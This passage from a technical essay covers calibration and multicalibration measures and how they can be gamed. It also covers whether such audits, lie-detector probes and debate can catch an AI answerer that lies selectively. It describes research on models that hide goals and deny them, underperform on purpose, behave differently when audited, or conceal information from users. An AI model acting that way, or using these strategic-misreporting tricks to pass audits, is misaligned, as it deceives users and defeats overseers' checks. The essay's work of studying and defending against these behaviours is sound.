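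Foster and Hart extend the method to several forecasters by treating each combination of their forecasts as a level set. They also give a randomised version that is itself calibrated, so nobody can calibeat it.

A natural baseline for an answerer is the table of base rates for each group. If the answerer's Brier score is no better than the table's, even after calibeating, its stated probabilities give no evidence that it can judge individual answers.

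## Whether misreporting can lower a calibration score

A forecaster with no knowledge can often pass a calibration check, and under the ECE and most other calibration measures, a forecaster that knows the true probabilities can get a better score by misreporting them. This matters whenever someone pays, ranks or trains forecasters by their calibration. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reports a tumour risk different from their own estimate to make their record look better calibrated.

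Suppose there are T cases with independent outcomes. The forecaster knows the true probabilities p₁, …, p_T and reports r₁, …, r_T before seeing any outcome. An error measure is

- *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error, whatever those probabilities are;
- *complete* if the expected error of every calibrated predictor shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows;
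- *sound* if the expected error of every miscalibrated predictor stays above some positive number.

The true probabilities can also stand for the forecaster's beliefs, since those are what it would use to work out its expected error.

A measure can easily satisfy some of these requirements without the others. A measure that is always zero is truthful and complete but useless. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because it need not shrink to zero for a calibrated predictor.

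### Saying the same thing every time

Hartline and colleagues consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster that reports these probabilities exactly almost never gives the same number twice, so each case forms its own level set, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Its ECE is therefore at least 33 points and averages about 48, however many cases there are. A forecaster that always says 50% has a single level set, and its ECE averages about 1.3 points over 1,000 cases. Even a forecaster that always says 51%, which is miscalibrated, averages about 1.5 points.

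The same trick works on any record. If a forecaster replaces all its forecasts with their average, their total stays the same, but all the errors fall into one level set, where those with opposite signs cancel. The ECE therefore can't rise, whatever the outcomes are. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same is true of the binned ECE and of several measures designed to avoid its jumps. One of these is the *smooth calibration error*, the largest total error one can get by giving each case a weight that changes only gradually with the forecast.

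Binning reduces the truth-teller's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. If the 1,000 cases fall equally into ten bins, the truth-teller's error is about 3.9 points, still three times the error from always reporting 50%.

### Two bins and a random boundary

Hartline and colleagues repair this with a measure that uses only two bins.

1. Pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1. Forecasts below q go into one bin and the rest into the other.
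2. In each bin, add up the differences r_t − y_t and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average the result over all values of q.

For any bin B, the expected square is

E[(Σ_B (r_t − y_t))²] = (Σ_B (r_t − p_t))² + Σ_B p_t(1 − p_t).

The term (Σ_B (r_t − p_t))² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero if the forecaster reports truthfully. The other term comes from chance. Misreporting can move cases from one bin to another, but every case is still in exactly one bin, so the chance terms add up to the same total.

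This depends on adding the squared errors without further scaling. The table shows the effect of chance on 100 fair coin flips when the forecaster says 50%, or very close to it, each time.

| | One bin of 100 | Four bins of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the typical errors | 5 | 10 |
| Sum of their squares | 25 | 25 |
| Sum of the squares, each divided by the bin's size | 0.25 | 1 |

The ECE adds up absolute errors, and the usual squared version divides by bin size, so a forecaster can lower either score by putting everything in one bin. Dividing by size does no harm if all bins hold the same number of cases, which one can ensure by sorting the forecasts and cutting the list into equal parts.

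A single bin would also give a truthful measure, but it would not detect the backwards answerer, which gives 40% on medicine and 100% on law, because its average is right. With two bins, the random boundary separates medicine from law 60% of the time. The totals are then −250 and +250, and the measure comes to 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075. The random boundary also prevents small changes in the answers from causing large jumps in the measure. Splitting the constant 70% into 70.1% and 69.9%, which added 19.9 points to the ECE, adds only 0.00004 to the two-bin error, because the boundary rarely falls between the two values.

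In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that the expected value of such a measure for a calibrated predictor is its expected Brier score divided by the number of cases. With 1,000 cases whose true probabilities are drawn at random from the range 1/3 to 2/3, a forecaster who reports those probabilities therefore gets 0.000241, and one who always reports 50% gets 0.000250. The truthful forecaster has the lower error, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. This is unavoidable, since both forecasters are calibrated and a complete measure must give both an error near zero. The Brier score itself is better for rewarding informative forecasts.

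### Where the two-bin argument stops

The chance terms add up only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose an answerer gets the same question in English and in Spanish, and its two answers are both right or both wrong, with a 50% chance of each. If it says 50% both times, its two-bin error is 0.25. If it says 25% and 75%, the expected error falls to 0.203, because the bin boundary separates the two answers half the time. An auditor should therefore remove near-duplicate questions before using the measure.

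An answerer also chooses which answer to give. Lu and colleagues describe a question where one option has a 50% chance of being right and another has a 10% chance. Giving the better answer with 50% confidence adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the chance term. Giving the worse one with 10% confidence adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the worse answer scores better. They fix this by adding the fraction of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. If the chosen answer has a chance q of being right, the contribution becomes q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q², which is 0.75 for the better answer and 0.99 for the worse one.

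Lu and colleagues also tested how much truthfulness matters in practice. They trained a small image classifier 40 times on different amounts of data, saved many versions during training, and compared each version's calibration error with its classification error. Under the ordinary binned ECE, the rank correlation was 0.97 with 2,000 bins but −0.28 with five, so with few bins the more accurate versions tended to look worse calibrated. With a truthful measure computed separately for every class, the correlation was 0.99 with 2,000 bins and 0.88 with five. With the corrected measure for the top answer, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.27.

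These results show that the choice of bins can reverse a ranking, but they are weaker evidence that the truthful measures assess calibration better. When the predictor is calibrated, those measures nearly equal a scaled-down accuracy score, so they agree with accuracy to some extent by construction. Lu and colleagues also warn that their guarantees on rankings may fail for language models whose confidence is poorly calibrated after training.

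### Cancelling earlier bad luck

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can use later rounds to cancel earlier errors. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, describe a sequence of fair coin flips followed by equally many rounds whose outcome is certain to be 1. A truthful forecaster predicts 50% for each flip and 100% for each later round. With 500 rounds of each, the number of 1s among the flips typically differs from 250 by about 9, which gives an ECE of 0.9 points.

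A strategic forecaster says 5/8, or 62.5%, on every flip. About 250 of the 500 flips come up 1, while the forecasts add up to 312.5, a difference of 62.5. The outcome of every later round is 1, so each further forecast of 62.5% reduces the difference by 0.375. After about 167 such rounds the difference is gone, and the forecaster says 100% for the rest. It has now said 62.5% on 667 rounds, of which 417 had outcome 1, almost exactly 62.5%. If the flips had produced 30 more ones, it would have switched to 100% sooner.

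Starting at 50% would not work as well, because if the flips brought too many ones, the later rounds could only add more. Starting too high makes it almost certain that later rounds can repair the error. The Brier score penalizes this misreporting, rising from 0.125 for the truthful forecaster to about 0.156.

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues introduced truthfulness as a requirement and showed that incentives to misreport are common. For every sequence of independent outcomes with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, the truth-teller's total smooth calibration error over T rounds grows like √T, while some other strategy keeps it below a power of log T. They propose computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the rounds and averaging over all subsets, so that the forecaster doesn't know which past errors to cancel. Under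 this measure, the truth-teller's expected error is at most a constant factor above the lowest possible.

Qiao and Zhao show that even this much is impossible for a complete measure that also limits how badly anyone acting on the forecasts can do. In their counterexample, the true probability of rain stays very close to 50%. It moves up slightly after each rainy day and down after each dry day, by steps that halve each time. By the end, it has rained on every day with a true probability below some threshold and on no day with one above it. Suppose someone carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above this threshold. If they follow a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, they are wrong every day. A measure that limits how badly this person can do must therefore give the truthful forecaster a large error, while a forecaster who always says 50% gets a small one. The example needs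 extremely precise probabilities, and adding a little random noise to them largely removes the conflict.

### No exactly truthful measure for sequences

Truthful, complete and sound calibration measures exist when all forecasts come before any outcome, but not when outcomes arrive one at a time, even when those outcomes are independent. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (August 2026), and Dewasurendra independently proved related results.

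The simplest example uses a measure that ignores the order of the rounds. Suppose n fair coin flips precede n rounds whose outcome is certain to be 1. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, every flip comes up 0, and a truthful forecaster, having said 50% each time, looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% in the remaining rounds, the outcome is 1 in exactly half of the 2n rounds, and the record looks perfect. A forecaster that does this after n zeros, and otherwise tells the truth, therefore has a lower expected calibration error than one that always tells the truth.

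For measures that depend on the order, Gokul and colleagues compare two kinds of random record in which every outcome is a fair coin flip. In the calibrated record the forecast is always 50%, while in the miscalibrated one it is 50% before a 0 and 100% before a 1. If the measure is complete and sound, the miscalibrated record has a higher expected error once there are enough rounds. So if the calibrated record is changed into the miscalibrated one a round at a time, at least one change must raise the expected error. The only effect of that change is to replace a 50% forecast before a 1 with 100%. After some history, then, forecasting 50% scores better than forecasting 100%, even though the outcome is certain to be 1. A forecaster facing a sequence that can produce this history has a reason to misreport.

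The history may be extremely rare. With 100 rounds, the proof guarantees a gain of only about 10⁻³² of the difference in expected error between the two records. Gokul and colleagues also construct a complete and sound measure that is very close to truthful. It subtracts an allowance for bad luck from the smooth calibration error, sets any negative result to zero, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. A truth-teller almost never exceeds the allowance, so a forecaster can gain little by misreporting. The Brier term gives every strategy some error, so the gain is also proportionally small.

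For long enough sequences of T rounds, a truthful forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest possible, with an allowance of T^(−α) for some α between 0 and 1/2. If the formula already holds at a million rounds, α = 1/4 gives a factor within two ten-millionths of 1. But the allowance is then about 3 percentage points, so the measure becomes nearly truthful at the expense of being much less sensitive to miscalibration smaller than that.

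### What groups change

Suppose again that all forecasts are made before any outcome, and that the groups are fixed in advance. The simplest group-wise measure adds up the differences r_t − y_t in each group, squares each total, and sums the squares. The earlier formula applies to each group separately, so truthful forecasts minimize the expected error even if the groups overlap. But any forecasts with the same total as the truthful ones in every group do equally well, so the measure tests only multiaccuracy.

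Multicalibration also sorts the members of each group by stated value. The table shows the effect on the thousand questions, with the cell rates as the true probabilities and the two subjects and two languages as the groups. The figures are expected sums of squares, not divided by T².

| Stated probability | Group totals only | Sorted by stated value as well |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate of each cell | 320 | 320 |
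| 90% on medicine, 50% on law | 320 | 2,820 |
| 70% on everything | 20,320 | 20,320 |

With plain squares, sorting detects the subject predictor without giving anyone a reason to misreport. The chance terms add up to 320 in every row because each case still counts once for each of its two groups.

The incentive to misreport returns under the usual definition of multicalibration error, which adds up absolute errors and takes the worst group. Suppose the true chances for the 250 legal answers in Spanish are spread evenly between 40% and 80%. A forecaster that states each chance exactly would have an ECE of about 45 points on these answers, while one that always says 60% would have an ECE of about 2.5 points. A table of base rates therefore scores better than a forecaster that can judge every answer. Using more groups makes the table longer but doesn't remove the incentive to report base rates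 instead of the true chances.

Scoring a forecaster by its worst group can reward misreporting even when the errors are squared. Consider two groups of one question each, where each answer has a 10% chance of being right. If the forecaster reports 10% for both, the larger of the two squared errors averages 0.162. If it reports 19%, the average falls to 0.154, because the larger error depends on whether at least one answer is right, and the chance of that is 19%. Qiao and Zhao note the same problem with measures that take the worst of many truthful scores. In large groups, chance errors are nearly symmetric, so the gain almost disappears.

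Groups can still limit how far a forecaster strays from the truth. In the sequences studied in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, each case reveals its true probability. With about log³(T) suitable groups, the forecasts' expected total distance from the true probabilities is at most about log T times the expected multicalibration error. The groups split the range of probabilities in many different ways, so overstatements in one part of the range can't cancel understatements in another. Large misreports are therefore penalized, but this doesn't make the measure exactly truthful. For a fixed sequence of cases, a group-wise measure is still a function of the forecasts and outcomes, so by the result of Gokul and colleagues, it can't be exactly truthful if it is complete and sound.

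If all forecasts are made before any outcomes are revealed, an exactly truthful measure for overlapping groups is easy to build, although nobody seems to have published one. The measure is a weighted sum of the two-bin errors within each group, with the weights fixed in advance. Truthful forecasts minimise every term and therefore the sum. Lu and colleagues average over the classes of a prediction in the same way. The weights can favour small groups, because misreporting can't change a group's size.

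But a sum can hide one bad group. Suppose there are 1,000 separate groups of 100 answers, each with a 50% chance of being right. If we square the gap between the forecast and actual number of right answers in each group and add the squares, chance contributes about 25,000 and varies by about 1,100 from sample to sample. Overstating confidence by 20 points throughout one group adds at most 400, which is less than that variation. An auditor can use the sum to reward forecasters, but has to check the groups separately to find the one where the forecaster is overconfident.

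## Whether an answerer can lie on selected questions and still pass

The misreporting described so far aims at a better score, but an answerer might also misreport to make users believe something false. *Selective dishonesty* means giving honest answers to most questions and confident falsehoods on a chosen few. For example, an answerer might give sound medical advice in general but lie about the side effects of one company's drugs. Average calibration can't rule this out, and multicalibration can only if some group picks out the lies and there are enough of them.

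### Honesty and calibration

Calibration compares what an answerer reports with what turns out to be true, whereas honesty compares it with what the answerer believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. An answerer that believes a medical myth and repeats it with 95% confidence is honest but badly calibrated on that subject. An answerer can also be dishonest but well calibrated.

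The best-known test of honesty in language models is MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Evaluators first ask the model about the claim neutrally, several times and in different ways, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model under pressure, for instance by casting it as a company's spokesperson, and count it as a lie if the model contradicts its earlier answer. A separate accuracy score measures whether the belief was correct.

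Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% to 63%. The best models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard now have honesty scores of about 96%, but the 25–35% of responses that are evasive or involve unclear beliefs also count as not lying.

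Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it that way. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but "low-harm". This is mild selective dishonesty, since the model was choosing which falsehoods were acceptable.

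MASK cannot observe an answerer's beliefs directly, so it infers them from the answers given without pressure. An answerer that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest.

### Fifty lies in a thousand answers

Suppose an answerer states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 medical answers. Fifty are deliberate falsehoods, and 900 of the other 950 (94.7%) are right.

| | Answers | Right answers expected at 90% | Actually right | Difference |
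|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 50 | 45 | 0 | −45 |
| Honest answers | 950 | 855 | 900 | +45 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The answerer is perfectly calibrated on medical questions because it offsets the lies by understating its confidence in its other answers, saying 90% when it believes 94.7%.

Calibration limits how many lies the answerer can offset in this way. A fraction v of the answers given with confidence v must be right, so at most a fraction 1 − v of them can be lies. That allows up to one lie in ten at 90% confidence and one in a hundred at 99%. Average calibration therefore gives users some protection, especially when they rely only on very confident answers. Exact multicalibration applies the same limit within every group in the family.

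The Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090. If the answerer had reported its real beliefs, 94.7% for the 950 answers and 0% for the 50 falsehoods, it would have scored 0.95 × 0.947 × 0.053 = 0.047. So the lies nearly double the score. But an honest answerer whose answers each had a 90% chance of being right would also score 0.090, so only someone who knows what honest reports would have scored can see the gap. Calibeating, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed so far, doesn't reveal the gap either, because 90% is the correct frequency for the level set.

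### When a group exposes the lies

To expose the lies, a group must separate them from the answers that offset them. Let λ be the lies' share of all answers, and let v be the probability that the answerer states. Suppose a group contains a fraction a of the lies and a fraction b of the honest answers, and that the honest answers in the group are right as often as the rest. The lies in the group produce a shortfall of a·λ·v. The honest answers produce a surplus of b·λ·v, because over all answers the surplus equals the shortfall. The group's multicalibration error is therefore

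λ·v·|a − b|,

and the answerer fails if this exceeds the tolerance α. In the example, λ·v is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The table supposes that all fifty lies are about one company's drugs.

| Group | Lies in the group (a) | Honest answers in the group (b) | Error | Tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medical questions | 100% | 100% | 0 | Passes |
| Questions in English | 50% | 50% | 0 | Passes |
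| Questions about heart disease | 60% | 45% | 0.007 | Passes |
| Questions about any drug | 100% | 40% | 0.027 | Fails |
| Questions about the company's drugs | 100% | 2% | 0.044 | Fails |

The auditor can detect the 50 lies without guessing which company they favour, by checking the group of questions about any drug, even though that group also contains 380 honest answers.

Lies can also be too rare to detect. Even a group containing all the lies and nothing else has an error of only λ·v. With 11 lies in 1,000 answers, the error is 0.011 × 0.9 = 0.0099, just under a tolerance of 0.01, so the answerer wouldn't need to understate its confidence elsewhere. At this rate, a service that answered a million questions a day could tell 11,000 lies a day and pass. Measuring the error relative to the group's size would catch them, as long as the group has enough graded answers.

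### Lie detectors as groups

A group needn't be a topic. If the record of each answer includes the model's written reasoning or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing the answer), the answers that a lie detector flags can form a group. Then a is the fraction of lies the detector flags, and b is the fraction of honest answers it flags by mistake. Researchers often report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a and 1 − b, so

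a − b = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something. One kind acts on the belief that the user is female. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but says it has no information when asked about the user's gender. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy on these models and the error it would reveal in the medical example if it performed equally well there.

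| Detector | Balanced accuracy | a − b | Error revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Language model reading the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.029 |

The first three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were only told to lie. The last one's lead is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies for which the hidden belief showed in the reasoning. They point out that this problem is hard to avoid. Researchers can't know that a model is lying until they have found out what it believes, so their tests leave out any lie where that belief doesn't show up somewhere.

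A weak lie detector can still be useful for testing multicalibration. Suppose the "did you lie?" probe flags 25 of the 50 lies and 190 of the 950 honest answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A flag doesn't show that an answer is a lie, since 88% of the flagged answers are honest. But the answerer stated 90% confidence in the flagged answers, and only 180 of the 215, or 84%, are right. That shortfall is about three times what chance would typically produce.

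More recent probes do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts in which a statement contradicts or agrees with something established earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on eight models with a hidden goal. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. No check that reads only the denial can tell these cases apart. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. The AUROC is the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest statement, so 50% is guessing. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. A simpler method, comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked, had about the same median AUROC.

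These results may not carry over to other kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained language models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave models the persona of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to recognise the false statements, though it isn't clear that a model playing such a part is lying.

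A lie detector is therefore worth adding to the family of groups, but it should not replace groups based on topics. We can also check the detector against outcomes, because flagged answers that are right as often as the answerer said give no evidence of lying.

An answerer could still pass if it chose which questions to lie on by a rule that no efficient check could recognise, because a and b would then be nearly equal for every group in the family. The best reply is that such lies are of little use for most purposes. An answerer that wants to promote a drug has to lie about that drug, and if the family includes questions about it, exact multicalibration allows at most one lie in ten among the answers stated at 90%, though each of those lies still deceives the person who receives it.

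### Labels that record what judges believe

So far we have assumed that the outcomes are correct. In practice, a person or another AI system often decides whether an answer is right, and an answerer can then pass by telling the judges what they already believe.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) focus on this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. Some of its plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's predictions take account of the trick, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The developers therefore train a *reporter* to answer questions about what the AI knows, using simple cases where people can tell what happened.

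Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* answers according to the AI's own model of the world. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. They disagree only when the person is fooled, which is when the answer matters most. If the training labels contain mistakes that a person would make, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them.

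Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that can be learned, every fully capable system is dishonest, because the best policy is to copy the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies the evaluator. The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favor one system over another when both perform equally well.

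Multicalibration doesn't help here, and a richer family of groups can make things worse. Suppose the judges share a misconception about 50 of the 1,000 medical questions.

| On those 50 questions | Stated confidence | Marked right | Error on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer | 95% | 0 of 50 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Repeats the misconception | 95% | 50 of 50 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |

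At a tolerance of 0.01, the honest answerer fails and the other one passes. The more groups the family contains, the more likely one of them is to isolate these questions and reveal the honest answerer's supposed error. The honest answerer could pass by giving the true answers with 0% confidence. That would forecast the marks well, but users would think the answers were wrong.

The best reply is to get better labels for some of the answers. Events settle some questions, such as whether a patient recovered. For others, a panel of experts can spend days on a random sample of the answers that ordinary judges mark in a minute. One can then treat the ordinary marks as forecasts of the experts' verdicts and check those forecasts by group. This would reveal the misconception in the table, unless the experts share it.

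Reading a model's internals helps somewhat when the available judges share a bias. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models from Chinese developers often make false statements. A judge with the same training would mark those statements as correct. Yet probes distinguished false responses from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. The test used only clear-cut responses, and the probes' training data had reliable labels. Probes may be less dependable on subjects where no person knows the answer.

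### Outcomes nobody learns

A lie can keep the evidence against it from being recorded. If an answerer tells a patient that a lump is harmless, the patient may skip the biopsy that would have shown otherwise. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which past decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. A check that uses only the recorded outcomes can't detect lies about the rest, so an answerer that can predict which outcomes will be recorded can lie about the others and still pass.

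An auditor can prevent selective lying by drawing a random sample of answers after the answerer has given them and checking each one against the truth. The answerer then can't know which questions are safe to lie about, although the auditor may need a large sample to cover every group.

Some outcomes can't be known, such as whether a patient who took one drug would have recovered on another. An auditor can sometimes still check calibration, because that requires only frequencies in groups. A randomised trial shows how often similar patients recover on each drug, and the auditor can compare these rates with the answerer's forecasts. For a unique event, such as the outbreak of a war, no trial can show what would have happened otherwise.

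### Audits unlike real use

The answerer may also behave differently in an audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on a free account. When the system prompt marked the customer as a business, a probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt marked a free account, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, no more than its false-positive rate. An auditor using a free account would have found nothing, perhaps because the model did not represent itself as having the goal in that role.

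Anthropic measures how often its models speculate that they are being tested, and found that Mythos 5.1 does so about as often as earlier models. But the measure covers only suspicions that the model puts into words. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

The remedy is again to sample answers from real use. If the auditor picks them afterwards and looks only at the record, an audited conversation is no different from any other.

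Even real traffic doesn't represent every user. A doctor might consult the answerer only about unfamiliar drugs, where lies are hardest to notice. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proves that one predictor can serve many people who rely on it selectively, if it is multicalibrated for a family that includes their patterns of reliance. The guarantee allows an extra squared error of up to 6α/P, where α is the tolerance and P is the share of cases in which the person relies on the predictor. If α is 0.01 and P is 5%, the bound is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because squared error can't exceed 1.

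### Knowledge the answerer withholds

An answerer can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose it knows which of its legal answers in Spanish are right, and 60% of them are. It could report 100% confidence in the right answers and 0% in the wrong ones. If it reports 60% for all of them instead, it still passes any check that can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Multicalibration requires only the information that the groups can detect, so an answerer that knows more can withhold it.

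Tests of honesty often leave out this kind of concealment. MASK is designed to cover false statements, not omissions. Hopkins and colleagues note that a lie detector scores only assertions and that a model can conceal a great deal without making a false one. When Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

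One can at least test whether a source knows something that a given class of rules doesn't capture. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposed a statistical test of whether human experts have knowledge that no algorithm can replicate from the recorded data. For example, if a doctor can reliably say which of two patients with identical X-rays is ill, the doctor must know something that the X-rays don't show.

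Identical X-rays are rare, so Alur and colleagues use sets of cases that look the same to every rule in a class. In such a set S, every rule f satisfies

|Cov(f(x), y | S)| ≤ α,

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A multicalibrated predictor supplies these sets, because its level sets already use up what the rules can predict. If the expert's forecasts still covary with the outcomes inside S, the expert adds something. For rules that answer only yes or no, Alur and colleagues prove that a covariance above √(α/2) can't come from information that any rule in the class captures. For α = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.07.

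They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, comparing radiologists with eight algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But for 148 of the patients, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms predicted that the condition was present, so they cleared none of these patients. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this set but missed 16% of the ill ones.

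An auditor can run the same test with the answerer in place of the expert. Of the legal answers in Spanish, 60% are right. An answerer that gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one has a covariance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which proves that it has information the groups don't capture. If it gives 60% every time, the covariance is zero, as it would be for an answerer with no such information. So the test can show that an answerer has extra information, but it can't show that an answerer has none.

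To find withheld knowledge, the auditor needs a signal other than the stated probability, and the theory allows any signal, including free text. In the computer-security example from Fedorova and colleagues, the 87 answers had nearly the same stated confidence, but those whose reasoning treated several answers as plausible were wrong far more often. The covariance between that feature of the reasoning and the outcome is 0.097. Using this feature lowers the average squared error on those answers from about 0.19 to 0.15. So the reasoning contained information that the stated probability left out, though this doesn't show that the model withheld it on purpose.

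A model's behaviour on other tasks can also indicate what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply knowledge that they denied having. The French translation described above reveals a belief in the same way. An auditor who suspects that an answerer knows more about a subject than it admits can give it a task that is hard to do well without that knowledge. But the answerer can do the task badly on purpose. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in other languages.

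Other forecasters' guesses can also reveal information that a predictor leaves out, even if those forecasters are less accurate. In another of Alur and colleagues' experiments, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. A multicalibrated predictor was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of people 67.3%, but the people's guesses still predicted the outcome within every level set of the predictor that contained any test cases. If such guesses were added to the group family, an answerer would have to use what those people know to pass. It could still withhold anything that neither the people nor the available rules could predict, which could be most of what a very capable answerer knows.

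## Outcome indistinguishability as a guarantee in AI debate

An auditor who checks an answerer against a list of groups misses any lie that no group picks out. In *debate*, a second AI system looks for the lies. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, whose verdict is the training reward. The judge needn't follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One debater wrote the code, and the other says a certain function returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library the live system runs, and the judge can look that up.

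### Obfuscated arguments

Narrowing down a disagreement works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number N is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that N isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the claim into ten parts, each stating that N has no factor in one of ten ranges between 2 and √N. Exactly one part is false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to know which range contains the smaller factor, and no fast way to find this is publicly known. If the honest debater guesses, it will usually pick a true part and lose.

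Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after running into it in experiments with human debaters. The original theory of debate had avoided it by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor N. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dropped that assumption, but its debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

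### The prover and the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the *prover* answers the question and still splits its claim into parts. Its opponent, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the flaw and only states probabilities.

1. The prover makes a claim and the estimator states a probability p that it is true. The prover earns a small opening reward if a random draw with that probability comes out in its favour.
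2. The prover says whether p is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0). It then splits the claim into q parts, with an agreed rule for combining their answers, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true".
3. The estimator states the probability that each part is true, given the answers to the earlier parts. A trusted random source draws the answers with these probabilities, and the rule combines them into a result m, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
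4. The prover receives w·s·(m − p) and the estimator loses the same amount. The weight w grows from round to round.
5. The prover picks one part to pursue. The estimator's probability for that part becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round the remaining claim is simple enough for a human judge, whose verdict replaces m.

After the opening reward, the prover can gain only by knowing which way a probability is wrong. In the factoring example, suppose neither side can do better than guess which range contains the factor. The estimator gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the range doesn't contain the factor and loses 0.9 if it does, before weighting. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Splitting the range into ten again gives the prover even less basis for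 a bet, because each smaller range has only a 1% chance of containing the factor.

The estimator's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If it treated the ten parts as independent, all of them would be true in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the draws. The prover could then gain by claiming that the estimator's original probability of zero for "N is prime" was too low. The estimator therefore has to make exactly one part false in every draw. For example, if the first three ranges in a draw do not contain the factor, it gives the fourth a 1/7 chance of containing it.

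### Where indistinguishability enters

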